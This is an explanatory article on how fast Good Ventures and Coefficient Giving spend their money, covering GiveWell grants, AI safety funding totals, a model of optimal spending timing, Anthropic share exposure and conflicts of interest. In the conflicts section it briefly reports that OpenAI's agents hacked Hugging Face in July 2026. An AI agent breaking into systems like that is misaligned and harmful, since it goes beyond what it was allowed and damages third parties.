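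Karnofsky called this guess very tentative and still recommended $50 million for GiveWell's charities. He did not want giving to swing by $100 million a year whenever his views changed, because grantees and other donors could not plan around that.

The argument from learning has held up well. AI safety did grow into a field that could use much more money, and the search for new causes found grants good enough to raise the bar for funding. But learning can also become an excuse for delay. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she wished they had moved faster on lead poisoning. They identified it as a possible cause in 2019 but were slow to act, partly because they chose to wait for more data.

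A shortage of good grantees limited spending at first. Open Philanthropy completed investigations of less than $20 million in grants in 2015 and just over $100 million in 2016, and stayed under its 5% budget in both years. Later forecasts often overstated the shortage. GiveWell expected to carry over about $110 million of its 2021 money from Open Philanthropy because it thought better opportunities would come later, but it carried over only about $20 million, according to a later GiveWell board document. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving doubted that GiveWell could spend all of its $175 million in 2026, but GiveWell spent more than twice that by the end of November.

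Habit may also make waiting look more reasonable than it is. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill noted that people accept very different spending schedules from charities than from foundations, and he suspected some bias.

### The case for speed

Coefficient Giving's main reason in July 2026 was that it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others. If new donors will soon fund the best grants, money does more good now than it will then, so donors who can already spend should give some of their money sooner.

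Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains why this is a gamble. The expected money depends on the value of very volatile assets, the share of those assets that goes to philanthropy, and the share of that giving that goes to global health. Because these three numbers are multiplied together, if each were half its forecast, only an eighth of the money would arrive.

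Open Philanthropy had made a similar bet before. In a November 2021 post, it listed new billionaire donors and the cryptocurrency boom among its reasons for expecting more money. Within about a year, its own assets had halved and the crypto exchange FTX had collapsed, leaving grantees of the FTX Future Fund in need of emergency support. GiveWell's forecasts of other donors' giving were also too high. It expected to raise $421 million from them in 2024 but raised $307 million. This time, some of the expected wealth is at least in publicly traded shares, but its owners haven't yet given most of it away.

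Charities also need time to grow. GiveWell went from 38 researchers to 79 in about two years, and was already planning for several times its current scale. Coefficient Giving is now offering up to $50 million or more each to new funds that could later absorb at least $100 million from other donors. If those donors don't give, the couple will have to keep paying or let the new organisations shrink, as GiveWell's plans did in 2022.

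Another reason is that AI could make the world much richer. Poor countries may then need less aid, so money for global health does more good if the couple spend it soon. Coefficient Giving called this a secondary factor in July, and Reid did not list it among his reasons in November. Berger and Reid disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

The couple's wish to spend faster seems to have become more important during 2026. Good Ventures already wanted to spend faster in December 2025, when GiveWell got only $175 million. In July, Coefficient Giving ranked this wish third among its reasons and said that the prospect of more money had made it more willing to defer to the couple. By November, Reid was calling the wish the main reason.

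If the couple supply all of the November money and keep giving GiveWell $2.5 billion a year, those grants alone would use up a fortune of $24 billion to $30 billion in 13 to 19 years, assuming a 5% return. Any money they give to AI safety and their other causes would use it up sooner.

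## How much reaches AI safety and what could change it

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold in two years. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations). The figures for technical safety alone come from the organisation's chief executive's letter, published in March 2026.

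| Year | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Technical safety alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (September forecast) | No figure |

The $157 million went out in more than 200 grants, so the average was under $800,000. Grants have since become much bigger. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is larger than the technical safety total for 2025, although $52 million of it is conditional.

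These totals count money when Coefficient Giving commits it, and grantees may receive it over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. AI safety groups will therefore spend much less than $1 billion of this money in 2026. The totals also combine the couple's money with other donors', and they may leave out some AI policy grants, since the category doesn't mention policy.

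Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, has published a map of its funding that adds up to $2.9 billion. That total combines past grants with projections, so it doesn't show how much the field has received to date or how much it gets in a year. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's three totals above add up to about $1.5 billion, part of which is also a forecast.

### AI safety's share of the total

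Coefficient Giving directed over $650 million in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, and about 26% of that went to AI safety. In 2025 it directed just over $1 billion, and about 35% went to AI safety. The true shares are slightly lower because both totals are minimums.

AI safety's share of 2026 giving is harder to work out, but it is probably below half. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year, and AI safety would be about half of that. But Berger told Smith in late August that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025, which would put its total above $2 billion with four months to go.

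The next table uses 25% as a low share and 50% as a high one.

| Total giving per year | AI safety at 25% | AI safety at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $250 million | $500 million |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $3 billion | $750 million | $1.5 billion |

AI safety would get less from $3 billion at the low share than from $2 billion at the high share, so forecasting its funding requires both the total and the share.

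The split can change a lot in a year because GiveWell's allocation is so large. The $1.5 billion that Reid announced for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 is more than Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. If half of the new malaria money is also counted and AI safety funding stays at $1 billion, AI safety's share would fall below 29%.

A rising AI share doesn't necessarily mean less money for other causes. Berger wrote in March that Coefficient Giving still faced some zero-sum choices between funds, but that nearly every fund had a higher budget in 2026.

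### What limits spending besides money

In the same letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". He was worried about his grantmakers' time, which they could use to increase grants to existing organisations or to help create new ones. Creating an organisation takes far more work per dollar at first, but it may be able to use much more money later. Berger wanted to put long-term growth first if the two goals conflicted.

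AI giving did increase, and by September it was on track to nearly triple. The $352 million committed in August alone slightly exceeded the 2025 total.

Bigger grants probably explain much of the difference, because they move more money for each hour of staff time. Coefficient Giving encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more, including for computing power and higher salaries. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It also simplified approval, so a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, its staff approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute.

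Staff time was still the main constraint in September. Coefficient Giving competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety. Berger planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 across all causes and was considering higher pay, but he did not expect to match the companies' pay.

The field also has few organisations that can use tens of millions of dollars well. In September Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving hopes to attract people who now work at leading AI companies, among others.

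New organisations may take years to become large. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, began as a student side project. It got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, and ran its first cohort with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. Resolution is starting with far more money, so its progress will help test whether a new group can grow faster.

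The couple also set their own limits on what their money funds. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas, including wild animal welfare and the possible moral status of digital minds. Groups in those areas could no longer count on its money, even if Coefficient Giving's staff thought their work was excellent. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The 2024 decision didn't affect most AI safety work, but the couple could make a similar one about any part of it.

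### How fast should AI safety money be spent?

The case for spending quickly is stronger in AI safety than in global health, because money saved for later may arrive after the most important decisions have been made. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model to find the best rate of spending. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can match people at most tasks.

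They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion at the time. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save. Savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% a year after a decade. The early rate is high because it includes new donors joining the cause. Each extra dollar spent in a year does less good than the one before, and influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

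Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The funder chooses the spending path that maximises

chance of success = ∫ p(t) × s(t) × d(t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and s(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. d(t) is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The chance s(t) follows an S-shaped curve, so early preparation helps little, then each step helps a lot, and finally the gains level off.

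The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a percentage of the remaining money each year.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

The last column shows ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different numbers in different places. If AGI is close, saving makes little sense. If it is far off and safety is hard, a small budget would achieve little now, so the funder saves until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

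They estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% a year and concluded that it should spend at least 5%. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best spending schedule raised the chance of success by a relative 2% to 39%, depending on the scenario.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 AI commitments equal 3% to 4% of the couple's fortune, if the couple supply nearly all of the money. Much of the fortune will go to other causes, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the model's. If the couple eventually want to give half of their fortune to AI safety, the commitments equal about 7% to 8% of that half. That rate would be reasonable if AGI were likely to arrive around 2050, but it is far below the model's rate for 2030. Coefficient Giving thinks AI powerful enough to transform the world could arrive within a few years. At a 25% rate, half the fortune would provide AI safety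 with $3 billion to $3.75 billion a year.

There are good reasons not to treat that as a target. The rates depend on guesses about how quickly the returns to extra spending fall and how hard AI safety is. The model also assumes that the funder can always find something worth funding, with slightly lower returns each time. In practice, a shortage of grantmakers or good organisations could make the last billion nearly worthless, and careless spending could damage the field's reputation.

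The model also simplified by treating all donors as one. If Good Ventures expects others to spend heavily later, it has more reason to spend now, but those donors may change their plans in response. The model contained errors too, including one that made the value of money spent after a clear warning that AGI was near depend on the units used for money. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after such a warning.

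*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and recommends spending at a much lower rate, about 3% of capital a year once the median date for AGI is within a few decades and less before then.

Cook's follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), examines how much a funder loses by being wrong about when AGI will arrive. A funder who was nearly certain of a medium timeline gained 40% by switching to the best plan for a short one after learning that AGI was close. A funder who made the opposite mistake gained only 20% by correcting it. On these inputs, expecting AGI too late is worse than expecting it too early.

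### What a fall in AI shares would do

AI safety funding increasingly depends on the value of the companies it is meant to make safer. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) called independent scrutiny of leading AI companies a "derivative" of their valuations, meaning its funding rises and falls with them.

The couple are less exposed to a fall in Anthropic's share price than many newer donors. If the price halved, their assets would shrink by about $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion, or 6% to 15%. The same crash could also hit Meta, which is investing heavily in AI. If Meta's shares halved too, and the couple own as much Meta stock as Forbes's estimate allows, they would lose up to about 30% of their assets in total.

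Other safety donors would lose money at the same time, so groups could not count on them to fill the gap. As a rough guide to the damage, halving the funder's starting money in Cook and Corlouer's model lowered the chance of success from about 32% to 22%.

A crash might also reduce the need for the money. If AI shares fell because progress had slowed, safety researchers would have more time. Very fast progress would probably push the shares up, giving donors more to spend when the work was most urgent. In that respect, it makes sense for a safety donor to own AI shares.

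But share prices can fall for reasons that don't make AI less dangerous. Higher borrowing costs or fierce price competition could lower the value of Anthropic's shares while its models kept improving. Safety groups would then lose funding and still face the same deadline. Donors can guard against this by selling some shares early and by paying for several years of work in advance.

### Conflicts of interest

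The Anthropic stake also raises doubts about independence. Coefficient Giving pays for research and policy work that could help or harm AI companies, and a higher Anthropic share price means more money for its main donors' causes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and given it $36 million the previous November, so money from Anthropic investors helped support an investigation of Anthropic's biggest rival.

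There is no evidence that this affected Redwood's work, and OpenAI chose Redwood itself. The harder test would be an investigation that damaged Anthropic.

Future donations could make the problem worse. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and asked Berger about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger said it was "definitely not". He thought Coefficient Giving had less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and said it shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation.

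The couple's main answer was to move their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. This addresses the suspicion that they want to get richer, but they still have an incentive to protect the value of money they hope to give away. Moskovitz's public call for Anthropic to slow down is some evidence that this incentive has not kept him from speaking out.

Coefficient Giving has a stricter rule for its own investments. It sometimes supports AI safety and biosecurity work at for-profit companies by investing in them. It says it will now immediately donate any shares it gets this way to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep the AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient Giving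 nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies.

The rule is a good one, but it covers only Coefficient Giving's investments, and the couple bought their Anthropic shares separately in 2021. The rule also leaves Coefficient Giving with a small indirect interest in the donated shares. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, and it may need to give the charity less of its own money if those shares do well.

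### The new AI donors

The couple may soon be much smaller donors than the people and institutions that own the AI companies. The table compares the couple's wealth with three other sources. Anthropic plans to give its fund 5% of the company's shares, and the table values those shares using the $1.5 trillion debut valuation that Pollard reported.

| Source | Approximate value | Plans |
|---|---|---|
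| Moskovitz and Tuna | $24 billion to $30 billion | Global health, AI safety and other causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | Include AI resilience and disease |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112 billion at the listing price | To give away 80% of their shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at the debut valuation | Largely undecided |

The OpenAI figure is the value of the foundation's 26% stake in the company (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). The co-founders' figure comes from Pollard. Anthropic's employees will also have money to give, and the company matches some of their donations.

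Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He based this on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Donors would have to spend 10% of those assets each year to reach $37 billion. At 5%, the legal minimum for private foundations, they would spend $18.5 billion.

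The $40 billion would go to every kind of cause, and Berger noted that it is less than 10% of all US philanthropy. If 2.5% of it went to AI safety, the new donors would match Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for 2026. A larger share is quite possible because many of them have close ties to people who worry about AI risk. But few have announced how they will divide their money.

Anthropic's fund may do little for independent safety groups. The company will own the fund, and Olson reported that Anthropic plans to keep doing much of its safety research in-house. Anthropic had shared little about which organisations the fund would support, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). It has ruled out using the fund for lobbying or political giving. A group that investigates Anthropic, or lobbies for laws that Anthropic dislikes,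 would probably still prefer money from Good Ventures, despite the couple's stake in the company.

The new money will also take time to arrive. OpenAI has not gone public yet, and the restrictions on Anthropic employees' shares last until spring. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of new donors anyway. It argues that AI safety groups need time to hire and expand, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.
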